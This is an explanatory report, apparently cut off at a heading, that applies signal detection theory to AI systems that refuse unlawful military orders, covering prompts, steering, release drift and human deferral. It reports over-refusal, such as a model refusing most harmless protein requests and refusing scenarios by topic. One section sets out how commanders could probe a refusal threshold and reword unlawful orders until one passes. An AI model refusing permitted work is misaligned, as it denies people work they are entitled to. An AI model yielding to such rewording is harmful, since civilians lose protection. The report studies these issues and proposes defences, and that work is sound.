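When only the threshold moves, H and FA rise or fall together. But both rates also fall if the new version refuses 90 or 65 unlawful orders, so the evaluator has to check whether they fell by the right amounts. The old d' and the new false-refusal rate predict what the hit rate should be if nothing but the threshold has changed:

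H = Φ(z(FA) + d')

Φ is the inverse of z and gives the share of the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. For the new version, z(0.05) + 2.49 = 0.84, so the predicted hit rate is Φ(0.84) = 0.80. A measured hit rate well above 80% would be evidence of better discrimination.

Distinguishing a real gain in d' from noise requires a large test. In a test with 100 lawful and 100 unlawful orders, a new version that refuses 90 of the unlawful ones shows an apparent gain in d' of 0.44, but the standard error of that gain is about 0.37. With 1,000 orders of each kind and the same refusal rates, the standard error would be about 0.12. Giving both versions the same orders usually reduces it further.

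### Changing the instructions

The simplest thing to change is the system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth tested eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, on 13 models. Answer prompts put direct help first, Refuse prompts put preventing harm first, and Clarify prompts tell the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. The other five concern evidence, conflicting instructions, commands hidden in quoted text, safe alternatives, and analysing harmful text without acting on it.

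Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the clearest also included instructions for doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. For the signal detection analysis, ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) answered the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

The choice of prompt family affected the criterion much more than it affected discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain) of 0.286 for the criterion, c, and 0.080 for discrimination, d'. Average c was lowest under Refuse prompts (0.302) and highest under Answer prompts (0.553), and all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts than under Answer prompts.

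Clarity had a similar effect. Average c fell from 0.506 for the vaguest prompts to 0.435 for the middle level and 0.363 for the clearest, while d' stayed close to 2.4. This is possibly because the clearer prompts mention refusing more often. Even in the Answer family, most of the clearest versions include an instruction to refuse in some cases.

These shifts are fairly small. For a model with a d' of 2.4, moving from the Answer average to the Refuse average would raise the hit rate from 74% to 82% and the false-refusal rate from 4.0% to 6.7%. Under the cost-minimising rule, that change would suit an army whose cost ratio had nearly doubled. The shift is less than a third of the distance between machines A and B, so turning one into the other would probably take more than a new prompt. The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, with a partial eta squared above 0.9 for both d' and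 c.

The requests were civilian, and nobody gave the models an order. The three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered only 28 to 30 of them, which is too few to measure any one model's d' well. But the main result also holds among the ten open-weight models alone, where partial eta squared for prompt family was 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d'.

The labels are a bigger worry. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with its final labels on only 72 of 105 responses. Most of the disagreement was over whether a response offered safe help, and the two agreed on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals. But all 105 responses came from the frontier models, so nobody checked the labels for the other ten models. A clarifying question also does not count as a refusal, so a machine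 that asked its commander to confirm an unlawful order would be scored as a miss.

Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated each ROC curve from a model's average d', assuming equal spread, so their curves are not threshold sweeps either. *RISA* (2026), which describes a system for inspecting a model's responses and choosing what to do with them, does report a sweep of a refusal threshold. Raising it slightly reduced wrongful refusals and weakened protection against harmful prompts, as the theory predicts. The best setting also differed between models, so an engineer cannot copy a threshold from one to another.

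### Adjusting the model itself

Engineers can also intervene inside a model by strengthening or weakening patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a response. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct patterns for different kinds of refusal, such as declining a harmful request or an incomplete one. Strengthening any of these patterns made the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, with nearly the same effect on error rates. The choice of pattern mostly changed how the model phrased its refusals. Joad and colleagues call this a "shared one-dimensional control knob", which fairly describes a threshold. They deliberately filled half of their test with prompts that the model had handled wrongly, so their error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

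Dong and colleagues studied readiness to act, which is roughly the reverse of readiness to refuse. Their test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is wise in a physical situation. For example, running a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but unwise in a dangerously humid one. Language models annotated what each tool does, and a fixed rule then computed how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room. Each question therefore has a score for the evidence in favour of acting, with the same neutral point for every model. Lawyers have no such rule for orders, so a refusing machine's criterion will always depend partly on which orders the evaluators chose.

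Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the test could measure the criterion well in 21 of them, and 18 of those were biased against acting. Some of this apparent caution was a bias toward answering "No". When the researchers reversed the question, such as by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of 16 models still mostly answered "No", which now meant acting. Anyone testing a machine with yes-or-no questions should therefore ask both whether it should carry out an order and whether it should refuse it.

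The researchers then adjusted the activations of five models and measured how often each called a software tool. All five became more likely to call the tool. The largest change was in Mistral-Small-24B, whose call rate rose from 37% to 55% as its threshold, c, fell from +0.39 to −0.13. No model's accuracy changed by more than four percentage points. Discrimination stayed roughly constant partly because the researchers considered only adjustments that kept d' within 25% of its original value.

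A second experiment by Dong and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained four models to imitate adjusted copies of themselves, then tested them on six other benchmarks. Readiness to act rose in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score. The area under the ROC curve changed by no more than about 0.01 where they could measure it.

The change in accuracy depended on how readily a model acted to begin with. Models that had been too reluctant to act gained up to six points. On one benchmark, Mistral-Small-24B already acted in almost every case where it should, so making it readier to act could add little except mistakes, and its balanced accuracy fell by almost ten points.

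By contrast, training on the correct answers raised sensitivity in all four models and raised accuracy on unseen FLIPACT questions by 17 to 24 points. It also moved the criterion, and the gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to the other benchmarks.

### A rise in d' without better discrimination

One of these results shows how d' can mislead. QuestBench tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it. After Qwen3-8B learned to imitate its adjusted copy, its d' on QuestBench rose by 0.72, a large apparent improvement, even though the area under its ROC curve fell slightly.

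The cause is that the two distributions have unequal spread. If their spreads were equal, z(H) would rise by one unit for each unit rise in z(FA), and d' would stay constant as the threshold moved. For Qwen3-8B on QuestBench, z(H) rose by 1.42 units for each unit rise in z(FA), so each unit added 0.42 to d'. The change in the model's criterion corresponds to a rise of about 1.6 in z(FA), which would by itself increase d' by about 0.7.

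A refusing machine could have the same problem in reverse. Suppose, as in the first section, that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 for unlawful orders and 1 for lawful ones. If the manufacturer raises machine A's threshold until it refuses only 5% of lawful orders, its hit rate falls to 87% and its d' rises from 2.49 to 2.75. The manufacturer could then truthfully report fewer wrongful refusals and a higher d', even though it changed only the threshold.

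Evaluators can avoid this mistake if the machine outputs its scores, because they can then compare the whole ROC curves. If it only obeys or refuses, they can run the old version under several system prompts to get several operating points, then check whether the new version's point lies above the curve through them. Prompts move the criterion only a little, so this covers a short stretch of the curve, but it is better than relying on one point.

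### When a new threshold is enough

Moving the threshold suits a machine that discriminates well enough but makes the wrong balance of errors. An army can check whether a machine discriminates well enough before changing its threshold. A hit rate of at least H and a false-refusal rate of at most FA require a d' of at least z(H) − z(FA). If the army wants the machine to refuse at least 85% of unlawful orders and no more than 10% of lawful ones, it needs a d' of at least 2.32. Neither machine A nor machine B meets this requirement at its current setting, but either could with a threshold of about 1.3. If the army wants 90% and 5% instead, it needs a d' of at least 2.93, and neither machine can meet that requirement at any threshold.

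The engineer also has to know which way to move the threshold. Dong and colleagues pushed five models towards acting on each of five benchmarks, and balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 cases. When they instead used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength, or to leave the model alone, it fell in only one. Fifty examples can show which error is more common, but they are far too few to certify a weapon.

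The trade-off applies to one machine at different thresholds and may not hold across different machines. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between wrongful refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. Llama-3-8B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and refused 11% of harmless ones, while Airavata did worse on both, at 12% and 41%. If all non-compliance with harmful requests counts as refusal, d' is about 4.0 for Llama-3-8B and 1.4 for Airavata. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a machine is safe because it refuses often.

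A buyer also cannot assume that a machine is still safe once it has stopped refusing lawful requests. Any claim to have fixed over-refusal needs hit rates from before and after the change. Without them, nobody can tell how much a higher threshold contributed to the gain that FitzGerald and colleagues reported for their modified military model.

### Thresholds that drift between releases

A threshold can also move unintentionally. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral-Small-24B. On FLIPACT's scale, where zero is neutral, the earlier release had a criterion of +2.18 and the later one −1.10. Their published accuracy figures imply that the earlier release approved about 44% of the actions it should have and 22% of those it should not have, compared with about 76% and 48% for the later release. Since d' was roughly 0.6 for the earlier release and 0.8 for the later one, they differed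 mainly in how readily they acted. Accuracy rose only from 61% to 64%, so an army that replaced the earlier release with the later one and looked only at accuracy would have noticed very little change.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found a larger shift in refusals. They gave 19 models matched requests for help with protein research that differed mainly in the protein involved. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the requests about harmless human proteins, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused every request in the most dangerous category. Nearly all of the refusals by Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, so the change may lie in a filter around the model rather than in the model itself. The effect on a researcher whose work was blocked would be the same in either case.

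Weidener and colleagues measure discrimination with Youden's J, H − FA, which fell from 0.667 to 0.234. But J also depends on the threshold. A machine with a d' of 2.49 has a J of 0.75 at machine A's threshold of 0.84 and only 0.55 at a threshold of 0.16. Because both versions of Opus refused all the dangerous requests, we cannot tell from their hit rates whether the newer one discriminates less well or just has a lower threshold. Dangerous requests difficult enough that the older version sometimes answered them would have helped to settle this.

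Updates can make models refuse less. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less by default than their predecessors. Models can also change without a new version number. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that published evaluations may not describe the model that a provider serves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

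An army that runs its own copy of a model avoids a provider's unannounced updates, but the settings around the model can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a Claude model that the provider said it would not alter. The model used extended reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in all runs of a later test. That could matter for refusal, because Dong and colleagues found that switching on reasoning made several models significantly more ready to act. Among models with at least 8 billion parameters, reasoning did not significantly improve sensitivity.

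The safest policy is to remeasure H and FA after every change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software, and at regular intervals even if nobody reports a change. *RADE* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of requests and recording the share whose outcome differs between versions. Evaluators should count changes from compliance to refusal separately from changes from refusal to compliance, with separate counts for lawful and unlawful orders. A lower threshold turns compliance into refusal for both kinds of order, whereas better discrimination does so for unlawful orders and turns refusal into compliance for lawful ones.

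Of 703 matched trials in Weidener and colleagues' study, 112 went from an answer to a refusal between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only one went the other way. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three trials changed in each direction, which could easily be noise. Models can give different answers to the same question without any update, so evaluators should first run the old version twice and measure how often its answers differ.

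## Improving discrimination

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Engineers have to raise d' to reduce both. The table extends the main example to other values of d', still with 100 unlawful orders in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 20. The figures are again invented, and each row uses the threshold with the lowest total cost.

| d' | Cheapest threshold | Unlawful orders refused, of 100 | Lawful orders refused, of 9,900 | Refusals that are right | Total cost |
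|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.10 | 14 | 177 | 7% | 1,906 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 58 | 356 | 14% | 1,197 |
| 2.5 | 1.89 | 73 | 291 | 20% | 833 |
| 3.0 | 2.03 | 83 | 208 | 29% | 542 |
| 3.5 | 2.21 | 90 | 135 | 40% | 331 |

Raising d' from 2.5 to 3.5 lets the drones refuse 17 more unlawful orders, more than halves the wrongful refusals and cuts the total cost by 60%. With a d' of 2.5, the drones could refuse the same number of unlawful orders, about 90, if the engineers lowered the threshold to 1.25, but they would then refuse 1,053 lawful ones, compared with 135 at a d' of 3.5. Most of the benefit comes from the better evidence, since the total cost would still fall to about 398 if the engineers raised d' to 3.5 but left the threshold at 1.89.

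### Facts, law and reasoning

To judge an order, a machine needs facts about the target, knowledge of the law, and reasoning that applies the law to the facts. Military researchers divide combat identification, the task of telling enemies from friends and civilians, in much the same way. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, describe situation awareness as providing the data needed to identify a target, and tactics and procedures as providing the knowledge needed to interpret them.

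A machine that knows the law perfectly can still discriminate badly between lawful and unlawful orders if it perceives the target poorly. Suppose such a drone has a camera so poor that its images of schools and barracks differ by a d' of only 1. If the order is unlawful exactly when the building is a school, the drone's d' for orders is also 1. It would refuse only 14 of the 100 unlawful orders, and further legal training would not help.

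Errors of fact and errors of law also compound. Suppose a machine gets the facts right for 90% of orders of each kind and, independently, applies the law correctly 90% of the time. Its final answer is right 82% of the time, including the 1% of cases where two mistakes cancel out, and its d' is 1.83. Perfecting either the facts or the law alone raises d' to only 2.56, while getting both to 99% raises it to 4.12. Engineers therefore need to find out which kind of error is limiting the machine's performance before they spend money on reducing the other. They could give the machine the true facts in writing and see how many errors remain.

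### Adding evidence

More evidence helps most when it is independent of what the machine already has. If two sources have discrimination d'₁ and d'₂, their errors are independent and the machine weights them in the best way, the combined figure is

d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

To raise its d' from 2.5 to 3.5, the drone would need a new source with a d' of 2.45, nearly as good as all its existing evidence combined. If the errors of the old and new sources had a correlation of 0.5, the same new source would raise d' only to about 2.86.

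Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice gives it double the weight it should have. For example, two intelligence reports may call a building a barracks because both copied the same old target record. A machine that treated the reports as independent would assign far too high a probability to the building being a barracks. One method Swets and colleagues describe avoids this by adding evidence one item at a time. At each step, the designer picks the item that adds the most to those already chosen, and weights it by how much it adds. The designer then tests the rule on cases not used to build it.

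Even a good rule can leave out a rare but decisive fact. Swets and colleagues repeat an old example in which a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema tomorrow, but he has just broken his leg. The drone's equivalent might be a radio message that refugees moved into the barracks this morning.

Bryant and Smith tested two aids that give soldiers evidence about who is a friend. They asked 24 volunteers to guard a simulated checkpoint and shoot only enemies. In some rounds the volunteers could aim a rifle-mounted device at a target and query it, and the device lit up if the target was a friend. In others they had a hand-held map of friendly soldiers' positions. Both aids raised the rate of hits (shooting an enemy), lowered the rate of false alarms (shooting a friend) and significantly raised d'.

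In a second experiment, the map was sometimes ten seconds out of date. The volunteers then shot significantly more friends, even when the researchers had warned them about the delay. Bryant and Smith found no significant change in d' and attributed the result to a stronger bias towards shooting. But hit rates barely changed, and more false alarms without more hits would normally mean a lower d', so the experiment may have been too small to detect a fall. Either way, evidence that helps when it is current can do harm when it is stale, and a warning may not be enough to prevent this. The target record at Minab was years out of date.

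Aids can also move the threshold. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers identified simulated people using software that highlighted some of them. Discrimination was better for highlighted targets, but the soldiers' threshold also varied with whether the software was more likely to highlight enemies or friends.

Evidence improves discrimination only if the decision-maker uses it. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 81 Australian officer cadets videos of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to shoot or hold fire. The cadets made the correct decision 77.6% of the time with clear video, and a different group did so 69.4% of the time with blurred video. Labels imitating those of AI software had no significant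 effect in either group. An article on the same experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggests that the cadets trusted what they saw over the labels, partly because the researchers had told them that labels could be wrong.

The cadets were right to be sceptical. Half the clips were wrongly labelled, so the labels were uninformative on average. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would also ignore labels that were nearly always correct.

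### How well models follow the law of war

*WARBENCH* tests more broadly how language models combine facts and law. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the countries and places disguised. In early 2026, the researchers asked nine models to act as a tactical commander and write a plan for each scenario. Three language models then graded the plans using checklists written by military lawyers. The compliance score is the share of applicable legal constraints that the plans respected.

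| Model | Scenarios refused | Legal constraints the model identified | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
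| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |

Refusal and compliance with the law have a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine models in the table, which does not quite support the researchers' conclusion that refusal is "completely decoupled" from compliance. Much of the correlation comes from the three small models at the bottom, which hardly ever refuse and usually break the law. Among the three commercial models at the top, refusal is a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less.

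The commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia. The researchers judged the violence and legal dilemmas in the two groups to be similar, so the refusals apparently depended on the subject of the scenario rather than on whether a lawful plan was possible. A machine that refused orders on that basis would have a low d' however often it refused.

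The models that identified more legal constraints also complied more, and the researchers infer that most violations come from failing to notice a constraint. This is plausible, but a more capable model would probably do better on both measures even if identifying constraints did not cause compliance. One published plan fails in a different way, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had the facts and cited the right rule but did not connect them. In that scenario, rebels hold a tall building next to a crowded maternity hospital. The model mentioned proportionality and banned tank fire at the building, but told snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, which the researchers say stood in the courtyard that the building shared with the hospital.

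Most of these results cannot be converted to d'. A compliance score of 92% means that the plans broke the law on 8% of the occasions when they could have. The 8% is somewhat like a miss rate, but there is no matching false-refusal rate. The models also wrote their own plans, whereas a refusing machine judges someone else's. A model that always proposed retreating might comply perfectly but be useless to an army. Drinkall's measures, which count how often models attack civilian and dual-use targets, have the same limitation.

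### Reasoning and compression

Five of the nine models could reason step by step before answering. Doing so raised their compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 for Qwen3.5-397B. In their written reasoning, the models more often checked whether a site was protected before choosing to attack it. The researchers suggest a version of this that takes little compute, prompting the model to state three critical legal constraints before giving its plan.

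As compliance rose, the quality of the models' decisions rose by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which covered choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting their own troops. This is weak evidence that reasoning improved discrimination rather than just making the models less likely to attack. Only a test with matched lawful and unlawful orders could establish this.

A drone may have to run its software on a small onboard computer. Engineers can shrink a model by quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. The researchers did this to the three small models, using a gaming laptop to stand in for military hardware:

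| Model | Compliance at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

Compliance fell by between 62% and 76% of its original value, and decision quality by between 21% and 45%. Even at 4 bits, the models took between 17 and 20 seconds on average and met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. These models were poor before compression, so the results do not show how much it would harm a better one. An army still has to test the version that will run on the drone, because results from a data centre may not apply to it.

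### Judging plans with a checklist

One part of *WARBENCH* does provide enough data to calculate d'. To check their graders, the researchers gave five models 27 cases in which human experts had decided whether a plan broke the law. Flagging an unlawful plan is much closer to refusing an unlawful order than writing a plan is. Each model graded the cases twice, once using its own judgement and once with the lawyers' checklists. With the checklists, average accuracy rose from 71.1% to 88.9%, and the average false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.2%.

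The counts can be worked out from the percentages. All the false-positive rates are multiples of one in thirteen, so 13 of the 27 plans must have been lawful and 14 unlawful. Claude Opus 4.6 was 77.8% accurate without a checklist, which is 21 correct answers out of 27. Its false-positive rate of 15.4% means it wrongly flagged 2 of the 13 lawful plans and passed 11, so the other 10 correct answers must be hits. The same reasoning gives the counts for the other results, and the last column applies the log-linear correction.

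| Model | Unlawful plans flagged, of 14 | Lawful plans flagged, of 13 | Corrected d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 → 12 | 2 → 0 | 1.4 → 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 9 → 13 | 2 → 1 | 1.3 → 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 → 12 | 3 → 1 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 → 11 | 3 → 1 | 0.8 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 → 11 | 3 → 1 | 0.8 → 2.0 |

Every model flagged more unlawful plans and fewer lawful ones, which a change of threshold alone cannot do. But these values of d' are estimates from only 27 cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rise of 1.3 has a standard error of about 0.9 if we treat the two rounds as independent, so that rise alone could easily be due to chance. The agreement between the five models makes chance less likely, but it is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because they all graded the same cases.

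The checklists turn broad principles into specific questions. On proportionality, for example, the grader compares the expected military advantage with the likely harm to civilians, using established cases as a guide. Some of the gain may come from learning how these particular experts apply the law, and lawyers elsewhere might disagree with them. A drone may also receive an order that raises a question missing from its checklist.

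Radiologists have improved in a similar way. *Reading and decision aids improved accuracy and standardization mammographic diagnosis* describes a study in which researchers interviewed five expert readers and worked out which features of a mammogram mattered. Radiologists then rated a list of those features, and a computer program weighted the ratings to estimate the probability of cancer. Swets and colleagues cite breast cancer diagnosis from images as a prominent example of statistical rules of this kind increasing accuracy.

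Checklists are also cheap compared with retraining, whose gains in sensitivity did not carry over reliably in Dong and colleagues' study.

### Missing and contradictory reports

*WARBENCH* also tested scenarios with sentences removed or facts replaced by conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6's decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40% of the information missing, and to 0.52 with 60% missing. With 40% of the information contradictory, it was 0.48. *WARBENCH* does not give compliance scores for these conditions, so the effect on legal judgement is uncertain.

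When information was missing or conflicting, the models rarely asked for clarification or became more careful. Without details about terrain and nearby civilians, they often just compared troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. A drone that did this at Minab might have detected that its camera images conflicted with the target record and still followed the record.

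In signal detection terms, missing evidence pulls the two distributions together. Under the cost-minimising rule, this does not always mean that the machine should refuse more often. If the drone loses all its evidence, it has only the base rate and the cost ratio to go on. In the main example, an order has a 1% chance of being unlawful, well below the 4.8% at which the rule switches to refusal, so the drone should obey every order. If the cost ratio were above 99, it should refuse every order.

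Neither policy is attractive, which is a good reason to look for more evidence before choosing. The drone could make another pass with its camera, query headquarters about when someone last checked the target record, or consult a human reviewer, who may have information it lacks. The software can only seek more evidence if it detects that some is missing, so designers should include the age and source of each report among its inputs.

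### When people shape the evidence

People can also make the evidence misleading on purpose. An enemy who wants the drone to refuse lawful orders could paint a playground beside a barracks or send false reports that an ammunition store is a hospital. A commander who wants it to carry out an unlawful order could describe a school as "building 14" and leave out the fence. Both reduce d', the enemy by raising the scores of lawful orders and the commander by lowering the scores of unlawful ones.

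If an enemy moves real families into a barracks to deter an attack, the law still protects them, and the attack may become disproportionate, in which case refusing would be correct. But if the enemy brings civilians out only when a drone is overhead, and the building is otherwise full of soldiers, the drone may refuse an order that would be lawful an hour later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the enemy can raise a lawful order's score by half a standard deviation and a dishonest commander can lower an unlawful order's score by the same amount. If both do so whenever it helps them, the drones' effective d' falls from 2.5 to 1.5. At the old threshold of 1.89, the drones refuse 54 unlawful orders instead of 73, and 815 lawful ones instead of 291. The total cost rises from 833 to about 1,727, not far below the 2,000 for drones that obey every order.

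A commander who knows the threshold and can predict an order's score needs to disguise only the 19 or so unlawful orders that score between 1.89 and 2.39. Orders below 1.89 will go through anyway, and disguise isn't enough to get those above 2.39 through. Without this knowledge, the commander would have to disguise all 100 to get the same result.

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In the standard model, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) sets out, a decision-maker first chooses a rule for classifying people, who then change their features if a better classification is worth the effort. The decision-maker therefore needs a rule that will still be accurate after people respond to it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) distinguishes manipulation from genuine improvement and finds that people close to the threshold choose manipulation,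 which takes less effort than improvement but, unlike improvement, is not certain to work. A commander could manipulate the classification by rewriting a sentence, whereas genuine improvement might mean waiting until a building is empty.

Keeping the threshold secret can lead to more mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes more mistakes than with a public rule, by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) in some settings, where γ measures how well people remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, that factor is 10. One reason is that people who are guessing at the rule may disguise themselves when a public rule would have shown them that no disguise would work, and this muddles the evidence.

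These are worst-case results for a rule that changes over time, so they do not predict how an army with a fixed threshold would fare. But commanders could probably discover a fixed threshold by sending orders and seeing which ones the drone refuses. They could also keep rewording an unlawful order until the drone accepts it. If each version had an independent 73% chance of refusal, at least one of five would get through 79% of the time. In practice the attempts would be correlated, so the figure would be lower. Designers can limit this by having the drone keep the evidence from earlier versions of an order and apply it to later ones, so that a commander gains nothing by deleting the fence from the description.

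Another defence is to rely more on evidence that is hard to fake. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) points out that people manipulate a classifier only if the result is worth the effort. Rewording an order takes almost no effort, less than building a convincing fake school. Designers could therefore give little weight to the commander's description and a lot to the drone's camera. Most commanders are presumably honest, and discounting their descriptions loses useful information, so d' would be slightly lower in ordinary use but would fall less under attack.

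Soldiers have similar problems with combat identification. An enemy could imitate the signal that identifies a friendly vehicle, and Bryant and Smith recommend encrypting such signals and changing the keys frequently. In an earlier experiment, *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (2009), they made some of the features that distinguish friends from enemies unreliable. The volunteers discriminated about as well as before, perhaps because other features still worked, but they changed how readily they fired. Bryant and Smith expect hostile groups to imitate civilians. If a drone's engineers responded by making it give less weight to signs of civilian life, real civilians would lose some of their protection.

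An ordinary test does not measure how deception affects discrimination, because nobody in it tries to deceive the machine. Evaluators could add a round in which one team tries to get unlawful orders carried out and another tries to get lawful orders refused, and report d' with and without the teams. Both teams should know the threshold and be able to resubmit orders, since real opponents may learn the threshold and resubmit orders too.

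## Adding deferral to a human as a third output

A drone that can only obey or refuse an order must do one or the other even when its evidence is poor. If it could also defer, it could pass the order to a human reviewer to decide. Reviews take time and attention, so the drone should defer an order only when a mistake would be likely or serious enough to justify the review.

Suppose that the reviewer is always right, which real reviewers are not, and that each review costs as much as 0.3 wrongful refusals. (This figure and the other costs below are invented, like those in the main example.) If an order has a probability q of being unlawful, the expected costs are:

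- 20q for carrying it out
- 1 − q for refusing it
- 0.3 for deferring it

The machine chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. Carrying out the order has a lower expected cost than deferring when 20q < 0.3, or q < 0.015. Refusing has a lower expected cost than deferring when 1 − q < 0.3, or q > 0.7. The machine defers when q is between these limits. For a cost ratio R and a deferral cost D, this deferral band runs from D/R to 1 − D.

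The formula that gave the single threshold of 1.89 also converts these limits into scores. With a d' of 2.5 and a base rate of 1%, they are 1.41 and 3.43. Here are the results for 10,000 orders:

| | Without deferral | With deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders carried out | 27 | 14 |
| Unlawful orders refused | 73 | 18 |
| Unlawful orders deferred | – | 68 |
| Lawful orders refused | 291 | 3 |
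| Lawful orders deferred | – | 776 |
| Total cost | 833 | 534 |

The drones defer about 844 orders, and both kinds of error fall. Without deferral, engineers would have to raise d' from 2.5 to about 3.0 to reduce the total expected loss this much. Outright refusals become much more credible, because 18 of the remaining 21 are correct, up from one in five. The drones now send their wrong suspicions to the reviewer, who will tell them to go ahead about eleven times out of twelve.

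Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, credits the idea of rejecting doubtful cases to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1957 in a paper on character recognition and further analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. "Rejecting" here means declining to classify something, not refusing an order. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes and equally serious errors. If a rejection is c times as bad as an error, the machine gives either answer only when it is more than 1 − c sure of it. When one error is more serious than the other, the two answers require different levels of certainty. The drone has to be 98.5% sure that an order is lawful before carrying it out, but only 70% sure that it is unlawful before refusing.

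### How much to defer

The best amount of deferral depends heavily on its cost:

| Cost of deferring | Deferral band | Orders deferred | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% to 90% | 1,728 | 6 | fewer than 1 | 299 |
| 0.3 | 1.5% to 70% | 844 | 14 | 3 | 534 |
| 0.6 | 3% to 40% | 472 | 21 | 17 | 722 |
| 0.9 | 4.5% to 10% | 185 | 26 | 134 | 827 |
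| 0.96 | none | 0 | 27 | 291 | 833 |

The deferral band disappears once the loss from deferring reaches R/(R + 1), about 0.95 here. This is the expected loss from either obeying or refusing an order with a 1 in 21 chance of being unlawful, where the two choices are equally bad. If deferring carries a greater loss than this, the machine does better to decide every order without asking a human.

Deferral also has diminishing returns. Going from 185 deferrals to 472 saves about 0.77 in errors for each extra order deferred, going on to 844 saves 0.43, and going on to 1,728 saves only 0.17. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope of this trade-off at any point equals the rejection threshold. An army can therefore choose thresholds based on how many orders its reviewers can handle, instead of starting from a deferral cost. If they can handle only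 472 of the 10,000 orders, the drones should use the thresholds for a deferral cost of 0.6, even if each review takes very little time.

On an ROC graph, a machine that defers has two operating points. Tortorella finds each one by moving a line, whose slope depends on the costs and the base rate, until it just touches the curve. For the drones, the upper threshold gives a hit rate of 18% and a false-refusal rate of 0.03%, and the lower one gives 86% and 7.9%. Evaluators need both pairs because the drones would seem to miss most unlawful orders if judged by the first alone, and to refuse hundreds of lawful ones if judged by the second alone.

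Deferral is not always worthwhile. Tortorella tested the rule on a diabetes dataset with seven combinations of penalties, and it helped in only three. When errors carried the heaviest penalties, the classifier deferred on 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones, so it decided fewer than half of the cases itself.

### When the reviewer knows better

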